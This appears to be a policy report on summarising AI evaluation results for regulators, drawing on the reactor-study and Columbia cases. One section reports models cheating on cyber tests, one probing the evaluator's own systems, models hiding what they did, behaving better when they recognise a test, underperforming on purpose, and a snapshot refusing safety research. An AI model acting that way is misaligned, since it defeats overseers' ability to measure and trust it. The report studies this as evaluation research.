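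This supports one-word verdicts only if the regulator cannot check anything, and often it can. Frechette (2017) sorts models of communication by whether the receiver can verify the message and whether the sender has committed in advance to a way of reporting. Sobel and Crawford assume neither. In other models, which *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* traces to Grossman and Milgrom in 1981, senders can withhold information but cannot lie about it. If logs are hard to fake, an evaluator with reassuring logs has good reason to produce them, and the regulator can suspect that an evaluator who withholds its logs has less reassuring ones. This works only if the regulator knows that the logs exist.

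In a third group, the sender commits to a test in advance and reports the result honestly. Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow set out the theory in 2011. Suppose the developer may design the test and wants as many releases as possible. With the original costs, its best design passes every harmless model and 45 percent of the dangerous ones. Of 1,000 models, 945 pass, and 45 of those are dangerous. The chance of danger after a pass is 4.8 percent, exactly at the threshold, so a regulator that releases a model when the two actions cost the same will release all 945. Its average cost is 4.5 per model, the same as if it had delayed every model without a test. The regulator has gained nothing even though the developer disclosed the miss rate, so disclosure isn't enough when the developer chooses the pass mark.

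The choice of audience may also help. Goltsman and Pavlov (2008), in *How to Talk to Multiple Audiences*, extended the analysis to two receivers and found that an adviser can sometimes be informative in public when it could not be in private. For example, an evaluator might want the regulator to worry less about the model and the grid companies to worry more, perhaps because it sells security advice to those companies. In private, it would understate the risk to the regulator and overstate it to the companies. In a single public report, either distortion would help it with one audience but hurt it with the other.

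### What the summary should contain

The calculations use only a few inputs, and a summary that supplies them can be short. The regulator already has the costs. From the evaluator it needs:

- **The question.** Which harm and which attackers the evaluator tested for, on which version of the model and with which safeguards. Otherwise p is the probability of something unspecified.
- **The result before the verdict.** The number of attempts, break-ins, doubtful results and crashes.
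- **The error rates.** The miss rate and the rate of false alarms at the pass mark, or how likely the result would be from a dangerous model and from a harmless one. If the evaluator gives a probability of danger, it should add the prior.
- **The evidence for the error rates.** How many models known to be dangerous the evaluator tried, and how closely they resembled this one.
- **The people behind the inferences.** Who chose the pass mark, who paid, and where someone can inspect the logs.
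- **The weakest point.** The smallest change in the assumptions or the count that would reverse the conclusion.

The fourth item reflects a distinction in *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* between direct uncertainty about a fact and doubts about the quality of the evidence for it. Two evaluators might each report a miss rate of 30 percent, one having missed 3 of 10 dangerous models and the other 90 of 300. The 95 percent confidence interval is about 7 to 65 percent for the first evaluator and about 25 to 35 percent for the second. Only the first interval includes 43 percent, the miss rate at which the decision changes. If the regulator has to decide today, only its average estimate of the miss rate affects which action is better. The width of the interval affects whether it should wait for more tests, which could easily change its mind if the interval is wide.

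In the release case, the whole list fits in a paragraph. Ashdown could write that the model, with its safeguards on, broke into the practice grid in 3 of 40 attempts and got halfway in 4 more. It could add that a harmless model is more than twice as likely as a dangerous one to break in exactly three times, and say how many earlier models this estimate is based on. It could also state that the developer paid for the test and that one more break-in would have made delay the better choice. A regulator can use all of this without knowing how Ashdown built the grid.

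### What the calculation leaves out

The miss rate is the hardest item to supply, because few evaluators have a set of models known to be dangerous. A regulator can instead work backward and ask whether the miss rate could plausibly exceed 43 percent. If nobody can rule that out, the pass may not justify a release, however confident the evaluator sounds. The review *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems* (2026) found limited guidance in research on AI systems about how evidence of uncertainty should affect thresholds for review or conditions for deployment.

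People may also disagree about the prior. After a model passes a test with a 30 percent miss rate, release is the better choice for anyone whose prior was below about 14 percent, and delay is better for anyone whose prior was higher. Parmigiani cites a 1962 result by Blackwell and Dubins that rational people who are "not too opinionated" will come to agree if they share enough data, but one test of one model is not enough. The evaluator can at least report the 14 percent threshold, so the two sides can see what they disagree about.

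The calculation also covers only the actions someone has included in it. Suppose the regulator could release the model to a few hospitals on a closed network, with a loss of 2 if the model is harmless, because other users have to wait, and 10 if it is dangerous. After a pass with a 30 percent miss rate, the average loss is 2.3 for this limited release and 3.4 for a full release. After a pass with a 60 percent miss rate, it is 2.5 for the limited release and 4.7 for a delay. The limited release is the best action in both cases, so the regulator no longer needs to know which miss rate is right. An agency could spend weeks determining the miss rate when it would have done better to look for another option.

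An unlisted danger is harder to deal with than an unlisted option. *Sherlock Holmes Doesn't Play Dice* notes that probability theory starts from a complete list of possibilities, so it cannot represent the suspicion that the list is missing something. The release case divides models into those that can break into a grid and those that can't. A model that fails every practice break-in but can talk a grid engineer into revealing a password would be listed as harmless in every table, and a lower miss rate would not reveal the mistake. The regulator can ask the testers what surprised them in the logs, even though it can't calculate in advance what the answer is worth.

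## Do readers take from a summary what its authors meant?

A summary can contain every number a decision needs and still give its reader the wrong idea. Authors choose what goes first, what goes in a footnote and which words replace numbers, and hurried readers depend heavily on those choices. Two American summaries, one about nuclear reactors and one about a space shuttle, misled decision-makers although competent people did the underlying work.

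### A reactor study and its twelve-page summary

In 1972 the US Atomic Energy Commission began a study of how likely reactor accidents were and how much harm they would do. Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology directed the study, which involved 60 people and cost about $4 million. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission published it in 1975 as the *Reactor Safety Study*, usually called WASH-1400, with a 12-page executive summary.

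The summary opened by comparing reactor accidents with other risks. It estimated that other accidents and natural disasters were about 10,000 times more likely to kill large numbers of people than the 100 reactors the country expected to have by about 1980. It put a person's yearly chance of dying in a reactor accident at 1 in 5 billion, compared with 1 in 4,000 for a car accident. By its estimate, a reactor accident that killed 1,000 people was about as likely as a meteor strike that did the same.

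A careful reader could find qualifications in the summary. According to notes under the graphs, the probabilities might be five times too high or too low. A footnote limited the graphs to deaths soon after an accident. Cancers appeared in a table on page 10, which showed that an accident with a yearly chance of one in a million per reactor would cause about 170 extra cancers a year, most of them within a few decades. Other figures in the summary imply that such an accident would probably cause fewer than ten early deaths, so the opening comparisons may have left out most of the deaths.

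The study had many critics, and in 1977 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission appointed a committee of seven, chaired by the physicist Harold Lewis, to review it. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) called the study honest and its method sound. But they found its error bounds "greatly understated", partly because data were scarce and the study dealt poorly with single causes that disable several safety systems at once. They could not tell whether its accident probabilities were too high or too low.

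The committee also criticised the summary, which the public and policymakers read far more than any other part of the report. It called the summary "a poor description of the contents of the report" that neither showed the full consequences of an accident nor sufficiently emphasised the uncertainty. Readers could hardly correct this from the main report, which the committee found "inscrutable". Lewis later told the Commission that the summary was really a public statement that reactors were safe compared with other risks, and that it should not have been attached to the study.

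The Commission accepted these findings. In January 1979 its chairman sent Congress a policy statement that withdrew "any explicit or implicit past endorsement of the Executive Summary" (Hendrie, 1979). The Commission also stopped regarding the study's estimate of overall risk as reliable, and told its staff to send out the study only with the committee's review attached. It still supported wider use of the method.

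People soon misread the withdrawal as well. The following week, viewers of *Nuclear Reactors*, an episode of The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, heard that the Commission had withdrawn its endorsement of the 1975 report, rather than of the summary. According to a record the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2024) released, the agency had to tell one correspondent that it "has not withdrawn support of WASH-1400".

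*Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study* argues that the study's numbers were probably too pessimistic, and at worst too optimistic by a factor of less than four. The numbers may therefore have been better than the study's critics feared, but the summary still encouraged more confidence in them than the study justified.

The summary also gave most prominence to some of the study's weakest results. The committee thought the study was better at ranking types of accident than at estimating the total risk. For example, the study had found that small leaks of cooling water and human error contributed a good deal to the risk, and the committee complained that the agency's research and rules did not reflect this. Two months after the withdrawal, an accident destroyed a reactor at Three Mile Island. In its own history, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission credits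 the study with predicting the importance of small leaks and operator error. A summary that began with the ranking would have shown regulators which types of accident to work on.

### The last line of a slide

In January 2003 a piece of insulating foam struck the left wing of the space shuttle Columbia 82 seconds after launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) describes how engineers estimated the damage with Crater, a formula that predicts how deeply debris will penetrate the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles. Earlier tests of Crater had used pieces of up to 3 cubic inches. The engineers thought this piece might measure 1,920 cubic inches, 640 times the volume of the largest piece tested. The board later put the ratio at 400.

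Crater predicted that the foam would go through the tiles and expose the aluminium underneath to the heat of re-entry. The engineers discounted this result, partly because Crater had overestimated the damage in tests. But those tests had used small pieces, so they did not show whether Crater would overestimate the damage from a large one.

The engineers presented their analysis on slides, one of which was titled "Review Of Test Data Indicates Conservatism for Tile Penetration". The slide had 11 short sentences on several levels below the title, and the last line gave the two volumes, 1,920 and 3 cubic inches. Edward Tufte, an expert on presenting information whose critique the board printed, noted that "significant" or "significantly" appeared five times, with meanings ranging from an effect detectable in a barely relevant test to enough damage to kill everyone on board. He suggested a different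 title, "Review of Test Data Indicates Irrelevance of Two Models".

Someone who read only the original title would have thought the damage estimate erred on the side of safety. Readers had to understand the last line to see that the engineers hardly had an estimate.

On the morning of 24 January, the engineers spent 40 minutes briefing a manager, Don McCormack, and stressed the uncertainties. An hour later McCormack gave the mission's management team a three-minute version without the slides, an extreme case of what March and Simon called uncertainty absorption. He mentioned "a lot of uncertainty" about the size of the debris and where it had hit, and said that one case remained unfinished, but he left out that Crater was far outside its tested range. When the chair, Linda Ham, asked whether no burn-through meant no catastrophic damage, he agreed. Nobody asked a technical question, and the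 official minutes omitted the foam.

Two days later an engineer, Rodney Rocha, wrote that he thought Ham had come away believing the analysis was complete. McCormack had told her it wasn't, but only in passing and just before giving her the conclusion.

Columbia broke up on 1 February, killing all seven astronauts. The board blamed the accident on more than the slide. Managers had also turned down requests for photographs of the wing, and some had decided that the foam was harmless before the analysis began. Ham correctly understood the engineers' conclusion that their analysis showed no danger to the flight, but she did not learn how little evidence supported it.

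Even a better slide about tiles might have missed the real damage, because the foam had hit the wing's leading edge, which was made of carbon panels rather than tiles. Warwick reported that in a test that July, a piece of foam punched a 16-inch-square hole in one of these panels.

### What people hear in "very unlikely"

Tufte's complaint about "significant" applies to many of the words that experts use for uncertainty. In 1951, colleagues of Sherman Kent, who later ran the CIA office that wrote intelligence estimates, wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". Kent meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour, but an official took the phrase to mean much less. When Kent asked the colleagues who had approved it what odds they had meant, their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent. He proposed giving each word a fixed range, so that "probable" would mean about 75 percent,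 but many analysts resisted.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate research for governments, adopted a fixed scale for words that express probability. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, tested whether readers follow it. They had 223 volunteers from the University of Illinois community read 13 sentences based on the panel's 2007 report. For each sentence, the volunteers gave their best estimate of the probability the authors had in mind, and the lowest and highest values the authors could have meant. Of the volunteers, 65 had no guidance, 67 could open the panel's scale at any time by clicking a button, and 91 saw a numerical range next to each probability word.

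The table shows how many people in the first two groups gave lowest and highest values that were both within the panel's range.

| Phrase | The panel's meaning | Within range, no scale | Within range, scale available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Above 90% | 3% | 6% |
| Likely | Above 66% | 8% | 16% |
| Unlikely | Below 33% | 9% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Below 10% | 5% | 7% |

This is a strict measure, since someone who understood "very likely" as 88 to 99 percent would fail it. But about half of the people in each group put even the lowest value the authors could have meant by "very unlikely" above 10 percent. Readers' best estimates also erred towards the middle of the scale. Some of the sentences may have confused readers because the researchers had rewritten them with double negatives, such as one about how unlikely it was that heat waves would not become more frequent. But readers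 did just as badly on the "very likely" sentences, which had no double negatives.

Readers did better when the range appeared next to the word in the sentence. A later study, Budescu, Por and colleagues' *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, found the same pattern in 25 samples from 24 countries, using 17 languages. People took the panel's words to mean probabilities closer to 50 percent than the panel intended, and adding the numbers helped.

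Even what the authors meant may be unclear. Dethier (2023), in *Interpreting the Probabilistic Language in IPCC Reports*, points out that the panel calculates its likelihoods with two kinds of statistics that define probability differently. He concludes that the panel's likelihood terms express only how compatible the evidence is with a claim, as scored by some method. If he is right, a regulator cannot simply put the panel's "90 percent" into a calculation like those for the release case, which need the probability that the model is dangerous.

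Suppose Ashdown puts the chance of danger at 3 percent and writes that danger is "very unlikely". With the original costs, the regulator should release the model if the chance is below 4.8 percent. A regulator that takes the phrase to mean 15 percent will delay a model it should release. Learning the panel's scale would not solve this, because "below 10 percent" includes figures on both sides of the threshold. If Ashdown had instead written "very likely" and the regulator took this to mean 70 percent instead of 95, the mistake would not matter, because the regulator should delay the model at either figure. When the threshold is this low, Ashdown most needs to give numbers for small probabilities.

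### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

Evaluators may hesitate to give such numbers because they fear that admitting uncertainty will make them look incompetent. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, tested this in five experiments with 5,780 people, one of them run on the BBC News website. In the first, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment in Britain, tigers in India or global warming. Some read only an estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed. Others also saw a range, such as 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, or a sentence saying that the figure could be "somewhat higher or lower".

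These were the average ratings, with higher scores meaning more uncertainty or more trust:

| What people read | Perceived uncertainty | Trust in the number | Trust in the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate only | 4.14 | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Estimate and range | 4.78 | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Estimate and verbal caveat | 5.82 | 3.51 | 4.19 |

The range did not significantly reduce trust in the number or the source. The verbal caveat reduced both, though its effect on trust in the source was small and did not reappear when the researchers repeated the comparison. Across all five experiments, they found only a small loss of trust, mostly from verbal caveats. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2021) likewise describes a growing body of research in which openness about statistical uncertainty does not undermine credibility.

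An evaluator therefore has little reason to hide a range. But a regulator needs to know how much to trust a number, since one with a wide range deserves less trust than one with a narrow range. The second experiment is less encouraging on this point. The researchers showed some people a range half as wide as the original and others a range twice as wide. The width made no significant difference to how uncertain people thought the number was. Participants noticed that there was a range but seemed to pay little attention to its size.

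These readers were members of the public who read a few lines about unemployment and had no decision to make. A regulator would probably look harder at a range that affected its decision. Still, if Ashdown gives a range for its miss rate, it should also say whether the range includes the rate at which the regulator's decision would change.

### A table designed for decisions

Medicine has a standard format for this kind of information, the summary-of-findings table from GRADE, a system for rating medical evidence. The table has one row for each outcome that matters to patients, usually up to seven. Cochrane, an organisation that collects and assesses medical trials, reviewed the use of compression stockings on long flights. The row below comes from that review and covers passengers with a low risk of blood clots.

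| Outcome | Risk without stockings | Risk with stockings | Relative risk | People and trials | Certainty of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clot in a deep leg vein, without symptoms | 10 per 1,000 | 1 per 1,000 (0 to 3) | 0.10 (0.04 to 0.26) | 2,637 people, 9 trials | High |

The relative risk of 0.10 means that stockings prevent nine in ten of these clots, but the two columns before it show that 1,000 passengers would have to wear stockings to prevent about nine clots, none of which cause symptoms. The brackets give the 95 percent intervals.

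The last column rates the reliability of the estimate as high, moderate, low or very low. Reviewers lower the rating if the trials were badly run, had conflicting results, were too small, or involved different people or treatments from those in question. They also lower it if they suspect that researchers left unfavourable trials unpublished. The table also includes rows for deaths and for clots with symptoms, although nobody in the trials had either, so readers can see that the trials don't show whether stockings save lives.

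Rosenbaum, Glenton and Oxman (2010) tested the format on 33 people at a Cochrane meeting, giving some a review with the table and others the same review without it. On one question about the results, 93 percent of those with the table answered correctly, compared with 44 percent of those without. On another, the figures were 87 and 11 percent. People with the table took an average of 90 seconds to find the main results, compared with four minutes for the others.

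That trial was very small, and the participants knew Cochrane reviews well. Carrasco-Labra and colleagues (2016) compared the standard table with a new layout among 290 users of medical reviews. The new layout raised the share of correct answers by more than 60 percentage points on two questions, one about the difference in risk and one about the quality of the evidence. Many readers of the standard table had therefore misunderstood two things it was meant to make clear. Both trials tested whether people could find and understand the results, not whether they made better decisions.

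A table like this would have made the weakness in the Columbia analysis harder to miss. It would have rated the evidence for the damage estimate "low" or "very low", because the tests had used much smaller pieces of debris. A separate row for the leading edge would have shown that the engineers had test data there only for ice, not foam. But someone has to choose the rows and ratings, and engineers who believed that Crater overestimated damage might have rated its evidence too highly. Anyone who writes a reporting template for AI tests also has to decide which rows to require.

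### More detail or better interpretation?

Schwartz and Waters (2026), in *Real-World AI Evaluation*, argue that a lack of technical detail rarely holds decision-makers back. They are writing about FRAME, a forum based at Virginia State University that plans large trials of how people use AI in practice. They give the example of an "11% hallucination rate", a measure of how often a model makes things up. A manager seeing this figure doesn't know 11 percent of what, for which users or under what conditions, and more figures of the same kind may only add to the confusion. In their view, leaders most often need help combining complicated evidence into a simple "gist" about value and risk that they can act on.

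Both American failures support part of this argument. The reactor study had plenty of detail, but sending policymakers the whole inscrutable report would not have helped them. The Columbia investigators found that the information available during the mission was enough to determine what the foam had done to the tiles and the leading edge, according to the list of findings published by Spaceflight Now. The slide contained both volumes but lacked a plain sentence explaining that nobody had tested Crater on anything close to this size and that the engineers therefore did not know how bad the damage was.

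However, the decision-makers in both cases already had a gist. Policymakers had read that reactors were about as likely as meteors to kill a thousand people, and Ham had heard that the foam was not a safety issue. Both messages were simple and easy to act on, and neither gave any reason to doubt it. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board wanted more detail. It criticised NASA for relying on slides instead of technical papers, and noted that nobody on the management team had asked for a paper on the foam.

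Two cases cannot show which problem is more common. Investigators also tend to write at length about disasters in which someone had crucial information that nobody used, so famous failures probably make poor interpretation look more common than it is. Schwartz and Waters themselves don't think interpretation is enough, and they want new trials because better dashboards and training can't replace missing evidence about how people use AI.

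The two failures suggest that even a gist should include the weakest point of the analysis it summarizes. For Columbia, that was the difference in size between the foam and the test pieces. For the reactor study, it was how little data supported the probabilities.

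## What about an AI test could change the decision?

The weakest step in testing an AI model is often the inference from its score to a claim about danger. Birch saw no break-ins when it tested one model on one practice grid. To conclude that the model would not help anyone attack a real grid, Birch has to assume that it tested for the right threats, that its practice tasks stand in for a real attack, and that it drew out the most the model could do. It must also assume that the model didn't behave differently because it recognised a test, that the tasks weren't in the model's training data, and that the public will get the version Birch tested.

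*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that regulators should require developers to state such assumptions openly and defend them. Whether that is reasonable depends on how the assumptions fail and whether anyone can tell when they do.

### Threats nobody listed

Evaluators usually list the ways a model could cause harm, then build a test for each. Birch tests whether the model can break into a grid company's computers. If attackers would instead use the model to tamper with software from one of the company's suppliers, a pass on Birch has no bearing on that danger. Leaving a method of attack off the list makes a model look safer than it is.

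Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators may be able to justify their list when the danger comes from human attackers, if they can find every route the attackers would find. This is hard when the attacker could be a foreign government. It is harder when the danger is that a model will cause harm on its own, because the model may find routes that no human has thought of.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores the policies in which twelve AI companies describe how they will manage catastrophic risks. Most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks, because their policies concentrate on set categories such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. The scores measure written promises, so a company may search for unknown risks without having promised to. A minister can ask the evaluator which routes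 to a blackout it left out, and who outside its team looked for others.

### Tasks that stand in for an attack

A model's failure at a practice task is good evidence that it can't carry out the real attack only if every model that could carry out the attack could also do the task. If Birch's practice grid has a defence that few real grids have, a model that fails to break in may still be dangerous. Success at the task is good evidence of danger only if a model that can do the task could also carry out the real attack. If Ashdown's practice grid lacks defences that real grids have, a model that breaks in may be harmless.

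Some evaluators test what a model knows or refuses to do instead of staging whole attacks. *FUSE* (2026), a proposed framework for testing dangerous capabilities, warns that knowledge scores alone overstate the risk, since a model may know hazardous facts and still refuse to share them. Refusal rates alone understate it, since a model that refuses most requests may give usable help on the few it answers. Evaluators can't fix this by adding the two scores, because they are in different units.

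A model can also succeed at a task without having the skill the evaluator wants to measure. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes AISI cyber tests in which a model must hack into a simulated system to find a hidden string of characters. Every model AISI checked sometimes tried to cheat, for example by searching the internet for the solution or probing the software that ran the test. When a configuration mistake made a task impossible, one model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own systems, and set off a security alert.

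Undetected cheating makes a model look more capable than it is. AISI's staff read the records by hand and know of no successful cheating in their published results, but they say cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, the model whose release the US government restricted in June 2026. Asking a model whether it cheated is a poor check, because models often didn't admit what they had done and described it as wrong less than half the time.

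A non-specialist can judge whether a pass means much by asking whether someone could cause a blackout without being able to do the practice task. A grid engineer can probably answer this better than an AI expert.

### Help the model never got

*Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) treats a developer's result as a lower bound because weak elicitation can hide a dangerous capability. Someone with better software or a larger budget may get more out of the same model. *Frontier Lag* (2026) similarly argues that a capability claim that doesn't describe the elicitation is only a claim about one test configuration.

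Even a small choice of wording can affect a model's score. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured whether models can tell a record of a test from a record of real use. Earlier researchers had picked five questions that worked well on one model, GPT-4.1, and put them to every model. Li's team chose the best questions for each model separately, and this change alone raised some models' scores by up to 0.08 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

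A model might also underperform on a test on purpose. *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (January 2026), a summary of AISI's findings by the law firm CMS, reported that models could sometimes do this when told to, but that AISI had no evidence yet of any doing so unprompted.

Barnett and Thiergart suggest giving evaluators an advantage over human attackers. The evaluators could use a version of the model without safety training and train it further, while the public gets only monitored access. If the evaluators still fail, attackers with less access will probably fail too. This argument no longer holds if the developer publishes the model's weights, because attackers can then train the model further as well. It also doesn't cover a model that acts on its own. Evaluators would then have to reach the limit of what the model can do, and Barnett and Thiergart see no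 clear way to show that they have.

The regulator doesn't need to follow the details of elicitation to ask whether the model had more help in the test than any attacker will have.

### Models that notice the test

Models are fairly good at recognising tests. The 12 models that Li and colleagues studied scored between 0.76 and 0.89 on the same scale. Given one record of a test and one of real use, a model scoring 0.89 will rate the test as more test-like about nine times in ten. For Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, each company's newest model scored higher than its older ones, so models released since may do better still. Because the researchers asked the models outright, they treat the scores as an upper limit on what models notice unprompted. That holds only if the models answered honestly, which nobody has tested.

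Whether a model recognises that it is being tested matters most in tests of what it tends to do, as opposed to what it can do. It may behave well because it suspects that someone is watching, or badly because it thinks nothing in a simulation has consequences. Suppose a model recognises 80 percent of tests and always behaves well in those, but takes a harmful action in 5 percent of the tests it doesn't recognise. The evaluator will report a rate of 1 percent, when the rate in real use is 5 percent.

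The evidence that models behave differently when they recognise a test is mixed. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites an experiment in which Anthropic altered the internal workings of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to make it less likely to say it was in a test. In some cases the model then became more likely to take actions its developers did not want. Work by AISI and the company Goodfire, described in the LessWrong forum post *tracing eval awareness emergence through training of olmo 3*, found that newer open models mention being tested more often, and that this inflates their measured safety. But *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found only a weak link in open models between detecting a test and behaving differently, although it studied behaviour in detail in only one model.

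An evaluator can't solve the problem by throwing out the runs in which the model mentions a test. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 often recognises evaluations and doesn't always say so. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) used the internal activity of six models to separate test prompts from real ones, and succeeded in all six.

Some evaluators have withheld results or a verdict because the model seemed to notice it was being tested. Anthropic tested Claude Haiku 4.5 in staged situations where it could commit blackmail or attempt a murder, but chose not to publish the full results because the model had so often remarked that it was in a test, according to a passage the programmer Willison (2025) quotes. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess another model's alignment for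 a similar reason. A regulator learns more from such a refusal than from a pass that doesn't mention the problem. If the evaluator reports a pass, the regulator should ask how often the model seemed to notice the test and whether it behaved differently when it did.

### Tasks from the training data

If Birch's tasks and their solutions were on the web when the developer trained the model, the model may have memorized the answers. Researchers call this contamination. In a test of hacking skill, it makes the model look more dangerous than it is, because the model may fail on a new grid that needs the same skill. In a test of refusals, contamination can make the model look safer than it is, because the model may have learned to refuse the test's harmful requests but still answer others like them.

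The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists contamination among the reasons test results can differ from real use. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) discusses that report and points out that such problems create uncertainty but don't prove that a model has a hidden dangerous capability. Outsiders have difficulty measuring how much contamination affects results because they usually can't search a developer's training data.

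Keeping the tasks secret should help, though perhaps less than expected. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, simulated a market with six AI companies, an evaluator, a regulator and many kinds of users. When the evaluator kept its tests private, scores matched users' satisfaction better on most tests but worse on a few. The researchers offer the simulation as a source of hypotheses, and it can't show how large the effect is in practice. Anyone can ask Birch when it wrote its tasks, and whether the model could have seen them or their solutions.

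### The version people will use

Evaluators often test a model before the developer has finished it. When AISI studied whether models would sabotage safety research, one of the four models it tested was an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5. It found no confirmed sabotage, although the snapshot often refused to help with the research. Strictly, both findings apply only to the snapshot. Further training could make the final model safer or more dangerous, so the test could overstate or understate its risk.

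The model may also stay the same while the conditions it is used in change. Birch may have tested it without internet access, whereas customers will connect it to their email and servers. In a post about its own audits, Anthropic likewise says that how much a worrying result should change anyone's view of the risk depends on whether a similar situation could plausibly arise in real use.

New evidence can also change how much weight an old finding deserves. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, it raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from very low to low. It said that incidents during cybersecurity evaluations had made it less certain. A minister who had relied on the earlier rating would have wanted to know about the change.

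Here the regulator can ask what will differ between the model Birch tested and the one people will use, including its tools and safeguards.

### Declaring and justifying

Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose that developers publish a list of the assumptions behind their evaluations and justify each one. Outside experts would review the justifications. The developer could withhold anything that would give attackers a new method. If the developer gave no list, or the reviewers found the justifications inadequate, the developer would have to stop developing the model and, in some cases, stop releasing it. For high-risk systems, the reviewers would have to judge that the assumptions hold with very high probability.

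The burden of proof would fall on the party that wants to use the evidence, as it does under Rule 702. In the release case, the developer would have to explain why two hours was enough for each of Birch's attempts.

The proposal also covers forecasts about models that don't exist yet. Developers look for early signs of a dangerous capability and plan to stop when they see them. This works only if the signs appear before the capability does, and early enough for a test to catch them in time. Barnett and Thiergart think nobody can currently justify either assumption rigorously, because researchers don't understand well enough how capabilities develop.

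The main objection is that if nobody can justify some of the assumptions, requiring justification in practice bans the models the rule covers. Barnett and Thiergart accept that consequence. They would still run evaluations to gather information, but would not let anyone use the results to argue that a model is safe. A regulator that thinks delay also harms people may find this too strict. The rule could also encourage developers to write confident justifications for things they don't know. Nguyen warned of a similar problem with experts who must explain themselves to outsiders.

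The objection is weaker if the developer has another way to argue for release. Stelling and colleagues distinguish arguments that a model lacks a dangerous capability from arguments that safeguards would prevent harm even if it has one. The assumptions about practice tasks and elicitation support the first kind of argument. A developer that can't defend them could argue from its safeguards instead, though it would need evidence that they work. Failure to justify an assumption would then count against release but wouldn't always rule it out. How much it should count depends on whether the decision would change if the assumption were false.

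### What the law has asked for since

Lawmakers have moved part of the way towards this proposal. According to Stelling and colleagues, companies that sign the code of practice under the EU's AI Act must give the EU's AI Office a document describing how they manage risk. California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish such a document and allows fines of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its own policy. It is unclear what would count as a violation, partly because the policies are vague. Stelling's team scored twelve of them and found a median of 18 percent. All twelve scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk the company would accept.

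These laws make companies describe their plans, which is different from making them defend the assumptions behind a particular test. El Filali and Bedar find the same gap in American guidance as in the AI Act. The government's voluntary framework for managing AI risk calls for records of test sets, measures and tools, but doesn't specify how much evaluation is enough. The evidence the Food and Drug Administration wants depends on how a company will use an AI system, but the agency doesn't specify how to produce it.

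El Filali and Bedar think regulators have held back because testing methods change quickly and detailed rules would soon be out of date. This is a good reason not to write the number of attempts into a statute, but a much weaker reason to leave out the assumptions, since evaluators will have to choose threats and stand-in tasks whatever methods they use. A law could require an answer to each of the six questions above without saying how to run the test.

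### What reporting templates add

Without legal rules, researchers have written templates for reporting evaluations. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents the most ambitious, a set of online records built from published results for 5,816 models. Each card shows whether a reader could rerun the test, how complete the documentation is, who reported the result, and whether other reports of the same test agree.

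The cards have two views. The research view lists missing settings by name. The default summary view is for regulators and other readers without technical training, and describes the same gap in a sentence: "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." It also includes what a test measures, its main caveat and its intended use. All the policy workers the team interviewed wanted clear conclusions, because they have little time to piece together technical details.

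When Reuel and colleagues applied the cards to about 102,000 public results, they found these gaps:

| What they checked | What they found |
|---|---|
| Settings needed to rerun a test | At least one missing for 96.5% of results |
| Documentation of each test | Half of the tests had 10.7% or less of the items the cards look for |
| Number of parties reporting | Only one for 98.2% of pairings of a model with a test |
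| Agreement where several organisations reported | Scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of 181 cases |

Developers documented their own tests least thoroughly. Where a developer and an outsider had both reported on the same model and test, the outsiders reported 16.6 percent of the basic settings on average and the developers reported none. Others can't check whether a test was run well when its settings are missing, though the omission doesn't show that it was run badly.

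The cards help a regulator spot omissions more than judge which ones matter. They give no grades, and a fully documented test can still be a bad one. A card's main caveat is about the test in general, so a minister wouldn't learn from it that Birch's software crashed in a third of its attempts. The cards also include only items that are likely to appear in published documents. Under the framework behind the cards, evaluators are supposed to deal with contamination and test recognition before a test starts, but a card can't show that work if it wasn't published. Interviewees liked the cards, though Reuel's team hasn't yet systematically tested how well people can use them.

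STREAM, a 2025 standard, is narrower. It covers the reporting of chemical and biological tests, so a regulator worried about power grids could borrow its approach but not all of its details. In their comparison of 15 earlier tools, Reuel and colleagues judge that STREAM partly covers what a report should contain and has no separate view for policy readers. An agency deciding about a biological risk could require a STREAM report from the evaluator and have its own staff write the plain-language page. Barnett and Thiergart want someone to have to argue that the assumptions are true, which neither template requires.

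### Who can check which assumption

The regulator itself has to understand what the test assumes about threats and about the version of the AI. It decides which harms and attackers matter, so it needs to know whether the evaluator tested for the same ones. It also sets the terms of release, so it must compare them with the tools, users and safeguards in the test. It can do both without technical training.

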